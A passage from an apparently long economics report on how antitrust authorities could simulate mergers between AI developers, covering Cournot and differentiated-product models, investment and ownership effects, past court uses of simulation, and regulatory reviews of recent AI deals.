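An authority could learn about the slope by observing how the price responds to a change in demand. Suppose customers become willing to pay $1 more for any given quantity, so that demand is P = 26 − Q. The price response differs between the four cost assumptions. The last row of the table adds a market in which developers take the price as given, as in perfect competition, and their marginal costs rise by $1 with each extra trillion tokens.

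| Assumption | Price change when demand rises by $1 | Price change from the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot, k = 0 | +20 cents | +2.5% |
| Cournot, k = −0.3 | +9 cents | +1.2% |
| Cournot, k = −0.6 | −5 cents | −0.7% |
| Cournot, k = 0, rivals sold out | +33 cents | +5.0% |
| Price-taking, rising marginal cost | +20 cents | none |

An increase of 20 cents therefore doesn't prove that marginal cost is constant. In Cournot's model with k = 0, East sells until P = 12 + x, because each extra unit lowers the price on the x units it already sells. A price-taking developer whose marginal cost is 12 + x would sell the same amount as East at every price. But if two such price-taking developers merged and still took the price as given, the price wouldn't change.

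To tell these two cases apart, the authority would need to observe another kind of change. For example, if customers became more sensitive to price but were still willing to buy 10 trillion tokens at $15, Cournot firms would lower their price and price-taking firms would not. Any test of how firms compete also tests the assumed cost curve. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) explains that the economist needs one source of variation to estimate the slope of marginal cost under a given model of competition, and another to test that model.

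Chiang and colleagues train a neural network on data from many airline routes to learn how costs and markups together determine prices, instead of choosing a model of competition in advance. For the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, their method predicted a median price increase of 2.05%, and a standard simulation predicted 1.45%. The actual increase, estimated by comparing prices before and after the merger, was 2.92%.

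This approach needs many separate markets with different numbers of competitors, such as airline routes. But AI developers sell much the same models at the same list prices nearly everywhere. An authority could compare prices over time instead, but demand, chips and models have all been changing at once. Chiang and colleagues also caution that theory may be a better guide when a merger would create a market very different from any in the historical data.

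Engineering and cost evidence can still make some slopes more plausible than others. In a Cournot equilibrium, a 1% increase in a developer's output changes its marginal cost by 2k times its markup, in percent. At OpenAI's estimated markup of 43%, marginal cost would fall by 0.52% if k were −0.6. That is about twice the largest fall that the tradeoff between training and inference seems to allow, and serving costs are roughly flat for a developer with many copies of its model. The comparison is rough because the estimated markup is over average cost. Even so, a price fall without synergies looks the least likely of the four predictions for two leading developers. Over the first few months, when capacity is hard to add, whether rivals can expand matters more, because that alone changes the predicted price increase from 2.5% to 5%.

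## What do models with investment, growth and exit predict?

The simulation of East and West changed only the ownership of West. North and South stayed in business whatever the price, nobody trained a better model, and all tokens were interchangeable. In some economic models without these restrictions, a merger that would lower the price in a Cournot simulation leaves buyers worse off.

### Cost savings that drive a rival out

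In a Cournot simulation, a lower marginal cost for the merged firm always helps buyers. Ramos and Wollmann (2024), in *How Merger Synergies Can Harm Consumers*, show that a lower cost can hurt buyers if it makes a rival unprofitable. In their model, each firm first decides whether to stay in the market and pay a fixed cost. The firms that stay then compete as in Cournot's model, with constant marginal costs.

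Suppose instead that East buys South and West remains independent, with the same four developers and a price of $15. Training costs each developer $2.25 million a day. West sells 1.5 trillion tokens a day at a markup of $1.50 per million, so it just breaks even.

| Merged firm's marginal cost | Price if West stays | West's daily profit if it stays ($ millions) | Price after West decides |
|---|---|---|---|
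| $12.00 (no synergy) | $15.50 | +1.75 | $15.50 |
| $10.00 | $15.00 | 0 | $15.00 |
| $9.50 | $14.88 | −0.36 | $15.33 |
| $8.50 | $14.63 | −0.98 | $15.00 |
| $8.00 | $14.50 | −1.25 | $14.83 |

A marginal cost of $9.50 passes Farrell and Shapiro's price test, but West then loses money and leaves the market, and the price ends up 2% higher than before the merger. To benefit buyers, the merged firm must get its marginal cost below $8.50, which is 29% less than East's $12. In a simulation with fixed rivals, a 17% cut would be enough.

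Ramos and Wollmann prove that this happens whenever the least profitable rival only breaks even. A merger that would lower the price also lowers that rival's markup and sales, so it can no longer cover its fixed cost. If all firms are equal, the cost saving needed to keep the price from rising doubles when one rival exits. In their main example, with 14 firms and a demand elasticity of 1.5, the required saving rises from 5% to 10%. For four equal developers and the same elasticity, the formulas give 20% and 40%.

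Training is the kind of fixed cost that can put a rival in this position. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that even GPT-5 earned OpenAI less than the company had spent on R&D just before the launch. But in the economic model, a firm that loses money leaves at once, while AI developers stay because investors expect their sales to grow. An authority would therefore have to ask whether investors would still fund a rival's next AI model after the merger. A developer could also train a cheaper AI model and fall behind the frontier instead of leaving.

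A small number of developers is not evidence that one of them is close to leaving. With 14 equal firms, the fixed cost must be at least 88% of what each earns before paying it, or a fifteenth firm would enter. With four firms, the minimum is 69%, so each firm can keep more of its earnings as profit. A merger that only saves training costs raises the price and rivals' profits, so it does not push rivals out by making them unprofitable.

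Buyers might benefit for a while before the rival leaves. In the 14-firm example, if buyers value each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the merger is worth approving only if the rival takes at least 6.1 years to leave. AI developers decide whether to fund another model much more often than once every 6.1 years.

New entry is unlikely to solve the problem. The entrant must be efficient enough to make a profit after the rival leaves, but not so efficient that it would have entered before the merger. In one of Ramos and Wollmann's examples, an entrant with marginal costs 1% higher than the existing firms' needs fixed costs 37% lower than theirs. The weak rival could merge with another firm instead of leaving. That second merger needs a smaller saving to protect buyers than it would without the first, but economists know little about which firms can achieve such savings.

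In the 1960s, U.S. courts and agencies accepted the argument that efficiency could count against a merger, but they have mostly rejected that argument since the 1980s. Ramos and Wollmann do not know how often cost savings drive rivals out in practice. They suggest checking rivals' fixed costs, which often appear in company accounts, and setting the concern aside if the rivals are financially sound.

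### Different models at posted prices

Ramos and Wollmann find the same risk when firms sell different products and set prices, which is closer to how AI developers compete. Their calculations use methods that Nocke and Schutz developed for such markets. In one version of Nocke and Schutz's model, customers choose among products according to price, quality and personal taste. A firm with market share s sets a markup of

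v/(1 − s),

where v is the markup that a very small firm would charge. The share is a fraction of all potential sales, including those that no firm makes.

Suppose four developers each charge $10 per million tokens, have a marginal cost of $6 and win 20% of potential sales. The other 20% of potential customers buy from none of them. If two of the developers merge without synergies, they raise their prices by 8.6%, to $10.86, and the other two raise theirs by 0.9%. A Cournot simulation with linear demand and the same starting prices, costs, relative shares and market elasticity would predict that all prices rise by 10%.

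The merging developers' combined profit rises by about 4%, whereas in the Cournot version it falls by 22%. Nocke and Schutz prove that mergers without synergies are always profitable in their model, because rivals respond by raising their prices. Their model therefore avoids the puzzle of unprofitable mergers, but it also means we can't infer that firms expect real savings just because they want to merge.

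The saving needed to protect buyers is also smaller. Let d be the diversion ratio, the fraction of customers leaving one merging product who switch to the other. For two equal firms with one product each, Nocke and Schutz cite a formula that Werden published in 1996:

required saving = markup × d/(1 − d).

In the example, d is 25%, so each product's marginal cost must fall by a third of the $4 markup, or $1.33. In Cournot's model, it would have to fall by the full $4. A quality improvement that buyers value at $1.33 per million tokens would compensate them equally. This matters for AI because the main benefit of a merger might be a better model.

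Under the formula, no cost saving is enough if d is larger than marginal cost divided by price, because marginal cost can't fall below zero. At a margin of 85%, no saving is enough if more than 15% of the customers leaving one developer would go to its merger partner. At a margin of 30%, the threshold is 70%. Both thresholds assume that the margin is measured over marginal cost.

Nocke and Schutz's results support the HHI more than the Cournot results do. When market shares are small, buyers' loss from a merger without synergies is roughly proportional to the rise in the HHI. In the four-developer example, where shares are not small, this approximation underestimates the loss by 28%.

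They also limit Farrell and Shapiro's case for allowing some mergers that raise prices. In the version of the model where each product's demand has a roughly constant elasticity, any merger that harms buyers has a negative external effect if the elasticity of substitution between products is below about 5.7. Most published price elasticities for AI models are below 2, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution between developers' products is well below 5.7.

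The basic model's main weakness is its assumption that customers who leave a product spread across the others in proportion to market share. AI customers don't seem to do this. On OpenRouter, new Claude Sonnet models took users mainly from older ones. Nocke and Schutz extend the model by grouping similar products, and find that a merger within a group can raise the HHI by more than another merger and still need a smaller cost saving. An authority would have to find out where each developer's customers would go, and accept the model's assumption of constant marginal cost, which seems reasonable for a large developer with spare capacity.

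### Would a merged developer do more research?

*The Effect of Horizontal Mergers, When Firms Compete in Prices and Investments* (Motta and Tarantino, 2017) examines a claim made by European mobile operators in several merger cases that consolidation gives firms a stronger reason to invest. In the main model, firms with different products simultaneously choose their prices and how much to spend on lowering their marginal cost.

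A reduction in marginal cost is worth more to a firm that sells more. After a merger, the two partners stop competing for each other's customers, so they raise prices and sell less. They therefore invest less in cutting costs, which leaves their costs higher and raises prices a little further. Other firms gain customers and invest more, but buyers still lose in the standard demand models that Motta and Tarantino study, unless the merger makes research cheaper. Motta and Tarantino also give a sufficient condition for total investment to fall.

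For example, suppose two developers sell different models, and each sells 10 − 2p + r trillion tokens a day, where p is its own price and r is the other's. Each has a marginal cost of $4.50 minus x, where x is the reduction it achieves through research costing 4x² million dollars a day. When they compete, each chooses an x of 50 cents and charges $6. The table shows what happens if they merge, for different reductions in the cost of research.

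| | Reduction in marginal cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Merged, research costs the same | $0.37 | $7.07 |
| Merged, research 25% cheaper | $0.50 | $7.00 |
| Merged, research 50% cheaper | $0.79 | $6.86 |
| Merged, research 80% cheaper | $2.50 | $6.00 |

When savings are between 25% and 80%, the merged firm cuts costs by more than the competitors did, but buyers still pay more. Motta and Tarantino prove that such a range exists when two firms merge into a monopoly. So even good evidence that a merger would increase investment does not show that it would help buyers.

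The 50% row also describes a merged developer that can use every research result in both products. It spends about $2.5 million a day on research, compared with $2 million for the two competitors together, and charges 14% more.

In other models, a merger can increase innovation. *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (Denicolò and Polo, 2018) considers firms whose laboratories pursue the same discovery. A merged firm can avoid repeating work by putting its whole budget into one laboratory, which can make the discovery more likely if the returns to spending there don't diminish too quickly. *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation* (Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili, 2018) considers research that makes a product more attractive instead of cheaper to produce, and finds that a merger can increase or reduce such research.

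A better product attracts customers, and each customer is worth more to a merged firm because the firm's markup is higher. But the firm gains nothing from customers who switch from its other product. Suppose an improvement would attract 100 customers, and the merger raises the markup per customer from $4 to $5. The improvement is worth $400 before the merger. Afterwards, it is worth $450 if 10 of the customers switch from the merger partner's product, but only $350 if 30 do.

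Motta and Tarantino agree that a merger's effect on quality is ambiguous in general, though they identify two broad classes of models in which raising quality works just like cutting costs. They also find that a merger encourages investment more if firms benefit from each other's research, because each merging firm then takes the benefit to its partner into account. The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about research. If research only lowers a firm's own costs and merging doesn't make it more productive, the merging firms invest less because they sell less. A merger can increase investment if research raises quality or spreads between firms, or if merging avoids duplicated work.

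The conditions for an increase plausibly hold for AI developers. Some of their experiments probably repeat other companies' work, and much of their research aims at better models. Results also seem to spread, since technical leads shrink quickly. But nobody has measured how much research two leading developers duplicate, and in the Sutton example the merger made the remaining developers' models worse.

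Evidence from other industries is limited and mixed. Among the studies Motta and Tarantino cite, Ornaghi found that pharmaceutical mergers reduced innovation. Genakos and colleagues predicted that going from four mobile operators to three would raise prices and investment per operator, but found no evidence of an effect on total investment.

### Growing by investing or by buying a rival

Nocke and Schutz show that Nocke and Whinston's rule, under which an authority judges each merger against the current market, also works when firms sell different products. But the proof assumes that firms' costs change only through mergers. If firms can also lower their costs by growing, approving a merger may prevent growth that would have happened without it.

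Mermelstein, Nocke, Satterthwaite and Whinston (2020) study this trade-off in *Internal versus External Growth in Industries with Scale Economies*. Firms in their model reduce their costs by building up capital, either through investment or by merging, and an authority can block mergers at some cost. They compute the best policy numerically and find that it can differ substantially from a policy that considers only welfare in the period of the merger. Motta and Tarantino describe an earlier version in which two firms bargain over a merger to monopoly and an entrant with no capital appears afterwards. They report that the authority in that version should be stricter than the merger-by-merger rule suggests.

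A merger can lower prices and still leave buyers worse off than if the developers had grown separately. Suppose two small developers face demand of P = 14 − Q, where P is the price per million tokens and Q is trillions of tokens sold a day. Each has a marginal cost of $8 per million tokens and sells 2 trillion a day at $10 per million. At twice the scale, either developer's marginal cost would be $5. If they merge, they reach that scale immediately and the price falls to $9.50, so the merger passes the price test. If each expands by itself instead, competition lowers the price to $8. Compared with today, buyers gain $2.1 million a day from the merger and $10 million a day from separate growth. Over ten years without discounting, buyers gain more from separate growth unless the expansion takes longer than about eight years.

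Whether the developers would expand depends partly on merger policy. Suppose expansion costs each of them $6 million a day. If one expands, the other earns $3 million a day by expanding too ($9 million minus the cost), but only $1 million if it stays small. So both expand, even though each earns $4 million today. A merger would give them $20.3 million to share. If they expect the authority to approve it, they have good reason not to expand. Mermelstein and colleagues accordingly find that an authority can do significantly better if it can commit to a policy in advance.

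Which outcome is better also depends on the objective. At that cost of expansion, total welfare is $30.4 million a day with the merger and $24 million with separate growth, because the merger avoids paying for expansion twice. Separate growth gives higher total welfare only if expansion costs each developer less than about $2.8 million a day.

This trade-off matters more for small AI developers than for the leading ones, which have little scale left to gain on inference. A small developer could use its chips more fully by winning customers or by selling itself to a larger company. The model also assumes that firms can build capital if they pay for it. When chips are scarce, one developer's expansion may limit another's, which makes growth without a merger slower and less certain than in the example.

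### When one investor owns part of several developers

Firms with owners in common can compete less even without merging. This matters for AI because cloud companies hold stakes in developers. *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) models identical firms that decide whether to enter a market and then choose quantities. Each firm maximizes its own profit plus a fraction w of every rival's profit. The firms are independent when w is zero and act like a single company when w is one.

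With demand of P = 14 − Q and a marginal cost of $2, n developers each sell

12/[n + 1 + w(n − 1)].

Suppose training costs $8 million a day. Without common owners, three developers enter, each earns $9 million a day before training costs, and the price is $5. If w is 0.2 and three developers enter, the price would be $5.82 and each would earn $10.4 million. The third developer's entry would cut the other two's profits by $6.5 million each, and its owners count a fifth of that loss against its profit. Entry is therefore worth $7.8 million to them, which is less than the cost of training, so the third developer stays out. With two developers, the price is $6.50.

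Buyers are $12.4 million a day worse off than with three independent developers. Total welfare still rises by $2.4 million, because there is one fewer training run to pay for. Total welfare would be higher still with two independent developers.

Vives and Vravosinos reach a similar conclusion more generally: overlapping ownership usually reduces welfare. The main exceptions involve substantial increasing returns, where having fewer firms saves a lot of cost. They suggest that overlapping ownership could be beneficial in drug discovery, which has large research costs, but not among makers of generic drugs. AI training looks more like drug discovery, but buyers may not receive any of the saving. In their calculations with constant marginal cost, prices rise with w for a range of demand curves, even when overlapping ownership attracts more firms.

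Common owners also make Farrell and Shapiro's second condition harder to meet. An additional firm now lowers the price only if marginal cost falls less than 1 − w times as fast as the market price. In Amir's market with d = −0.3, marginal cost falls 60% as fast as the price, so the condition fails once w is above 0.4, and having fewer firms then lowers the price. Vives and Vravosinos note that marginal cost can fall steeply when firms choose how much cost-reducing research to do. For AI developers, the tradeoff between training and inference seems too weak to make marginal cost fall that steeply at current markups, unless w is large.

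Vives and Vravosinos's model treats every pair of firms alike, but a cloud company may own part of one developer, nothing of another, and a competing AI model of its own. A minority stake may also give the cloud company little influence over a developer's prices. Cloud companies sell computing capacity, so they can profit when one developer expands even if that hurts another developer they partly own. The model has no such supplier, and including one could weaken or reverse the effect on prices.

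## How have courts and authorities treated merger simulation and AI deals?

Few merger simulations have reached a U.S. court, and judges have given more weight to market definition and company documents than to the simulations. No published decision on a major AI deal appears to have used a simulation. Most of those deals involved a minority stake, a supply contract or a licence combined with hiring, and many reviews ended once the authority decided merger law did not apply.

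### Simulation in court

In 2008, Leonard and Zona could cite only one U.S. case in which an expert had testified about merger simulation results. It concerned Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, which made accounting and personnel software for large organisations. The Department of Justice (DOJ) sued to block the deal in 2004, arguing that few companies besides Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German firm SAP could serve the most demanding customers.

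The *Findings of Fact* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describe the simulation by Preston McAfee, who co-wrote the 1992 article on mergers with Williams. McAfee treated each sale as an auction with several rounds of bidding. The inputs were the vendors' market shares, their record against each other, and an assumed share of the software's value that customers kept. Raising that assumed share from 50% to 90% raised the predicted price increase from 5% to 11% for accounting software and from 13% to 30% for personnel software.

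Oracle tried to keep the simulation out of the trial. The DOJ replied that auction theory suited the way these companies bid for customers. The court heard the evidence and rejected the results, but it did not find fault with auction theory. It had already decided that the market was worldwide and included outsourcing firms and smaller vendors, one of which had sold software to the DOJ soon after the DOJ filed its complaint. The court therefore considered the market shares in the simulation unreliable.

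McAfee also found that Oracle's discounts were 9 to 14 percentage points larger when it competed against PeopleSoft. The court accepted that the two companies competed hard, but it wanted to know whether SAP competed just as hard for the same customers. The DOJ, which lost the case, had not given McAfee the SAP and PeopleSoft discount records that could have shown whether SAP did.

A Cournot simulation fared better in 2018, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a federal court to stop Tronox from buying Cristal. Both companies made titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, with a process that most North American customers required. The FTC's economist, Hill, presented two models. In the first, North American rivals could not expand, and the merged firm would do best by idling two production lines in Mississippi. That would raise the price by 23% and cost buyers $419 million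 a year. In the second, a Cournot model, rivals could expand, but the price would still rise unless the merger cut marginal cost by more than 74%.

Farrell and Shapiro's price test gives almost the same figure, a 73% cut in marginal cost. The public version of the ruling omits the two companies' market shares, but the merger raised the HHI by 726 points, which is consistent with two firms holding about 19% each. Hill estimated the elasticity of demand at 0.45. By the markup rule, each firm's margin is then 42% of the price and its marginal cost is 58%. To keep the price from rising, the merged firm would need a margin of 85%, so its marginal cost would have to fall to 15% of the price.

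The same arithmetic helps explain an objection from Shehadeh, the companies' economist. Based on the HHI figures, it appears that Chemours, a rival, had about 35% of sales, which would give it a margin of nearly 80% under the markup rule. Shehadeh argued that the model put Chemours' marginal cost far below its actual cost. He also pointed out that the model predicted a loss for the merging firms. Hill answered that Shehadeh had confused marginal cost with total cost, and that fixed-cost savings could still make the merger profitable.

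The court called some of these criticisms valid and declined to choose between the economists' models. It sided with the FTC because the merger was far above the HHI threshold and Hill's conclusions matched the industry's behaviour. For example, Tronox executives had described slowing production to support prices. In 2019, the companies agreed to sell two plants in Ohio and went ahead with the rest of the deal, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC settles antitrust suit with Tronox*.

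A Cournot simulation of AI developers would face the same objection about margins and would have less supporting evidence. Titanium dioxide producers held back output despite having spare capacity, whereas Anthropic told investors that a shortage of computing capacity would limit its sales.

The Dutch competition authority, NMa, dealt with a similar concern in electricity. NMa's *Approves Takeover of Reliant by NUON Subject to Conditions* (2003) explains that large producers could raise prices at peak times because buyers could not store electricity or switch to a substitute. The takeover increased Nuon's capacity from about 900 to 4,400 megawatts, out of about 20,000 in the Netherlands. NMa approved it on condition that Nuon auction off 900 megawatts in small lots. De Maa and Zwart's chapter *Modelling the electricity market* (2005) covers the economic modelling in the case. NMa later agreed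 to end the auctions in 2006 if Nuon transferred a new 800-megawatt power station to a competitor (NMa, *Nuon Does Not Have to Auction Electricity*).

Courts have also considered bargaining models. When AT&T, which sold pay television, bought Time Warner, the government argued that Time Warner's channels would become more expensive for other distributors. If a distributor refused to pay and lost the channels, some of its customers would switch to AT&T, so the merged company would have less to lose from a dispute. The DOJ (2018) defended this model on appeal as an application of widely accepted bargaining theory. According to JD Supra, the trial judge had found neither the theory nor the government's economist persuasive, and had relied partly on the DOJ's concession that the merger would bring significant efficiencies.

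### How close do predictions come to actual prices?

Craig Peters, an economist at the DOJ, compared simulated and actual price changes for five U.S. airline mergers of the 1980s in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (2006). He estimated demand from data collected before each merger, then predicted how the change of ownership alone would affect fares.

| Merger | Predicted increase | Actual increase |
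|---|---|---|
| Northwest and Republic | 19.8% | 7.2% |
| TWA and Ozark | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Continental and People Express | 6.4% | 29.4% |
| Delta and Western | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| USAir and Piedmont | 12.7% | 20.3% |

The simulations correctly predicted that fares would rise after all five mergers, but the predicted increases were off by about 10 percentage points on average. They also ranked the mergers badly. Continental's merger with People Express had the smallest predicted increase and the largest actual one. Peters traced most of that gap to changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed, which the simulation had held fixed.

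Other economists have objected that airlines are a poor test of merger simulation because none of the available models explains fares well. They also doubted the estimates of the actual price changes. In the later airline merger that Chiang and colleagues studied, a standard simulation predicted only about half the actual price increase.

A simulation came closer in a Swedish merger of two painkiller makers. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016) found that the merging firms raised their prices by about 40%, compared with a predicted 34%. A large increase was easy to foresee because the two firms were the only competitors in the largest segment of the market. The model was less accurate about individual firms. It predicted a larger increase for the smaller merging firm, but both raised prices by similar percentages, and one rival outside the merger raised its prices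 much more than expected.

Peters and the Swedish study both tested models in which firms set prices for different products, so neither provides direct evidence on the accuracy of Cournot simulations. Five airline mergers and one painkiller merger are also too few to give a typical error for any industry.

Two economists can also get very different results from the same data and the same model. *In Search of the Truth* (Knittel and Metaxoglou, 2011) simulated a merger of the cereal makers Kellogg's and General Mills and another of the car makers GM and Chrysler, using a popular demand model that lets customers differ in their tastes. A computer estimates the model by starting from a guess and searching for the values that best fit the data, but the search can stop at different values depending on the starting point and the search method.

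For cereal, the predicted price change ranged from a fall of 0.05 cents per serving to a rise of more than 50 cents. For cars, it ranged from $28 to $200. The cereal results varied with the starting point of the search for post-merger prices, even with the demand estimates held fixed. Some of the solutions satisfied the equations for maximum profit but were not equilibria, because a firm could have earned more by charging a different price.

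A simple Cournot simulation avoids the first problem because it needs no such search to fit demand. It can still have the second, as in Amir's market with several equilibria. An authority can check for this by starting the search from many different points and testing whether any firm would gain by changing its plans.

### What have authorities decided about AI deals?

No authority appears to have published a decision on a merger between two independent frontier AI developers. The reviews so far mainly concern deals between a developer and a large technology company. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight such deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The table includes several of these deals and some others that have drawn attention.

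| Deal | What the larger company obtained | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Access to models for about $650 million, and most of the staff | UK cleared it; EU referral closed; Brazil ordered a review; FTC opened an investigation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A large investment, a licence and a role as compute supplier | UK and Germany found no reviewable merger |
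| Amazon and Anthropic | A minority stake and a partnership | UK found no reviewable merger |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | A licence and the co-founders | Brazil found no reviewable merger; DOJ opened an investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | 49% for more than $14 billion, and the chief executive | Senators asked for scrutiny |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | A non-exclusive licence for $20 billion, and senior staff | Senators asked for scrutiny |
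| Nvidia and Hugging Face, 2026 | The whole company for $12.93 billion | DOJ is making inquiries; EU regulators are examining Nvidia's promises |

Microsoft's deal with Inflection came closest to a merger of two developers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger. It then asked whether the loss of Inflection would weaken competition in chatbots and AI models. Inflection had few users and was not a strong competitor in either market, so the CMA cleared the deal.

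The deal was below Brazil's revenue thresholds for mandatory notification, but Brazilian law allows the country's antitrust authority to call in smaller transactions. Vaithyanathan reports that the authority did so because it considered the deal equivalent in substance to an ordinary acquisition. In the United States, the FTC investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review, according to a letter to the two U.S. antitrust agencies that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

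The CMA ended its reviews of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic without deciding whether the partnerships harmed competition. It found that Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's partnership to qualify for review, and that Google's partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic. The FTC studied the partnerships but did not review them as mergers. It warned in January 2025 that such arrangements could lock in the dominance of large technology companies.

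The main concern about Nvidia's deal with Groq is competition in chips. Nvidia already dominates the market for chips that train AI models, and Groq designed chips for running them. The senators fear that Nvidia will extend its dominance to the second market. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license its technology to others, but its founder and its president have left for Nvidia.

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share open AI models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the DOJ is asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to close off a distribution channel or tie developers to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to competing hardware.

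SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did not remove an independent developer because Elon Musk already controlled both companies. Its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that relied heavily on other companies' models, could harm competition if SpaceX steered Cursor's customers to Grok or gave competing models worse access. No published merger decision appears to have assessed either purchase with a simulation.

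Simulation has played no visible role in any of these cases, probably for two reasons. When an authority decided that it had no power to review a deal, it didn't have to estimate the effect on prices. Many of the concerns are also about access to chips, computing capacity or customers, which Cournot's model of competing sellers leaves out. An economist could try a bargaining model like the one in the AT&T case, but would need to know what each company would lose if negotiations failed.

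Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepared training data for several developers, shows how quickly such concerns can affect a business. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many other customers cut ties after the deal because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. Scale dismissed 200 employees within weeks. A simulation of developers' token prices would not have captured these effects.

### Why so few deals reach a full review

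U.S. merger law covers acquisitions of another company's shares or assets. Companies must notify the authorities before most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million (Torys, *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector*, 2026). A buyer that hires a startup's team and takes a non-exclusive licence does not formally acquire the company, because the startup keeps its shares and its technology, even if few people remain to develop it. Such a deal can therefore close without advance notice even when it is worth billions of dollars.

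The authorities can investigate afterwards. A federal regulation also requires them to disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding notification and to look at the substance of the transaction. But a buyer may have had other reasons for the structure. It may want the engineers and have no use for the startup's products or customers.

When a firm holds a minority stake in an AI developer or supplies its compute, authorities may have to decide whether the firm controls the developer. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through its investment, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its position as exclusive compute supplier. UK law can treat gaining "material influence" as a merger, but Microsoft had held that influence since 2019. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, which would have counted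 as a new merger.

The CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and gained the right to use other suppliers. Later in 2025, OpenAI reorganised, and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs. In Vaithyanathan's view, OpenAI remained dependent, but in a different form that also stayed below the legal threshold. Still, having several suppliers normally makes a company harder to control, so the CMA had good reason to give this weight.

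Vaithyanathan argues more broadly that each deal can stay below the threshold while the same few companies gain influence over most leading developers. A supplier may also learn about a developer's plans from the developer's use of computing capacity. But Vaithyanathan accepts that a test broad enough to cover these arrangements could also catch ordinary investments, and that authorities would need new kinds of evidence to tell the two apart.

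In the EU, a full acquisition can escape review because the target's revenue is too low. The European Commission can normally review a deal only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. The Commission nonetheless reviewed and approved Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, which was also below the threshold. Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review the deal, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026.

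### Calls for more scrutiny and for faster clearance

The senators call licence-and-hire deals "de facto mergers" and want the authorities to block or reverse any that break the law. They argue that the deals concentrate talent and technology in the largest companies, which could raise prices and reduce innovation. They mention three deals made since their first letter on the subject in July 2024: Meta and Scale, Google and the coding startup Windsurf, and Nvidia and Groq.

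Some enforcers share their concern. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency would examine how these deals work and consider issuing guidance. FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that companies may hire skilled people mainly to keep them from competitors. According to Torys, the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division has called such deals a "red flag", and the European Commission is encouraging EU countries to refer those that fall below the usual thresholds.

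ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) argues for faster and more predictable reviews. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, says more than 90% of successful startup exits are acquisitions, so investors will be less willing to fund startups if buyers expect long delays. It cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that significant U.S. merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, before a review of that length ends.

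These averages cover only the small share of mergers that authorities investigate in depth. Knittel and Metaxoglou report that almost 97% of the roughly 45,000 deals notified in the United States between 1991 and 2009 went ahead without a full investigation. The 30-day first review also limits how elaborate a simulation an authority can build. Still, a startup's investors may worry about even a small risk of a long investigation.

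ACT also notes that the CMA investigated six AI partnerships, investments and hiring deals between 2023 and 2025 and cleared all of them unconditionally. It sees this as a sign that the investigations created uncertainty for little benefit. But several investigations ended because the CMA lacked jurisdiction, so those clearances are weak evidence that the deals were harmless.

The senators believe companies use licence-and-hire deals to avoid scrutiny, while ACT mostly blames the Biden administration, saying its threats of litigation made ordinary acquisitions too risky. The three newer deals on the senators' list came after that administration left office. ACT says the earlier threats still deter companies, but the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that these deals are a quick way to hire scarce engineers.

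The DOJ has since moved some way toward ACT's position. In July 2026 it introduced a model timetable meant to focus investigations on the main issues early, as Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports. It also began offering a more targeted form of its in-depth information request. Lawyers at Paul Weiss, quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, see the changes as friendlier to business than the previous administration's approach. The changes could make ordinary acquisitions more attractive to buyers that want to avoid delay, but they do not require companies to notify the authorities of licence-and-hire deals.

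## What should an authority do when the conditions fail?

A company that bought a leading AI developer outright could not avoid review the way licence-and-hire deals have. The authority would have to apply a legal test, but no test in the United States, the EU or the UK requires a simulation. If Farrell and Shapiro's conditions fail, the authority loses one kind of evidence about prices, but it still has market shares, company documents, customers' behaviour and any savings the companies can prove.

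### The legal tests

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) still apply. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the heads of both agencies kept them for continuity. In *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, Brown (2026) reports that an FTC lawyer finds the guidelines helpful because the AI industry is so volatile.

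The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply only to mergers notified from January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), so the 2004 guidelines still govern a deal notified in December 2026. The change may be gradual, because the Commission said it might use the approach in its April 2026 draft before the text was final, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026).

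The EU thresholds in the table are the 2004 ones, as listed in Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026).

| | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | May the merger substantially lessen competition? | Would it significantly impede effective competition? | Should we expect it to substantially lessen competition? |
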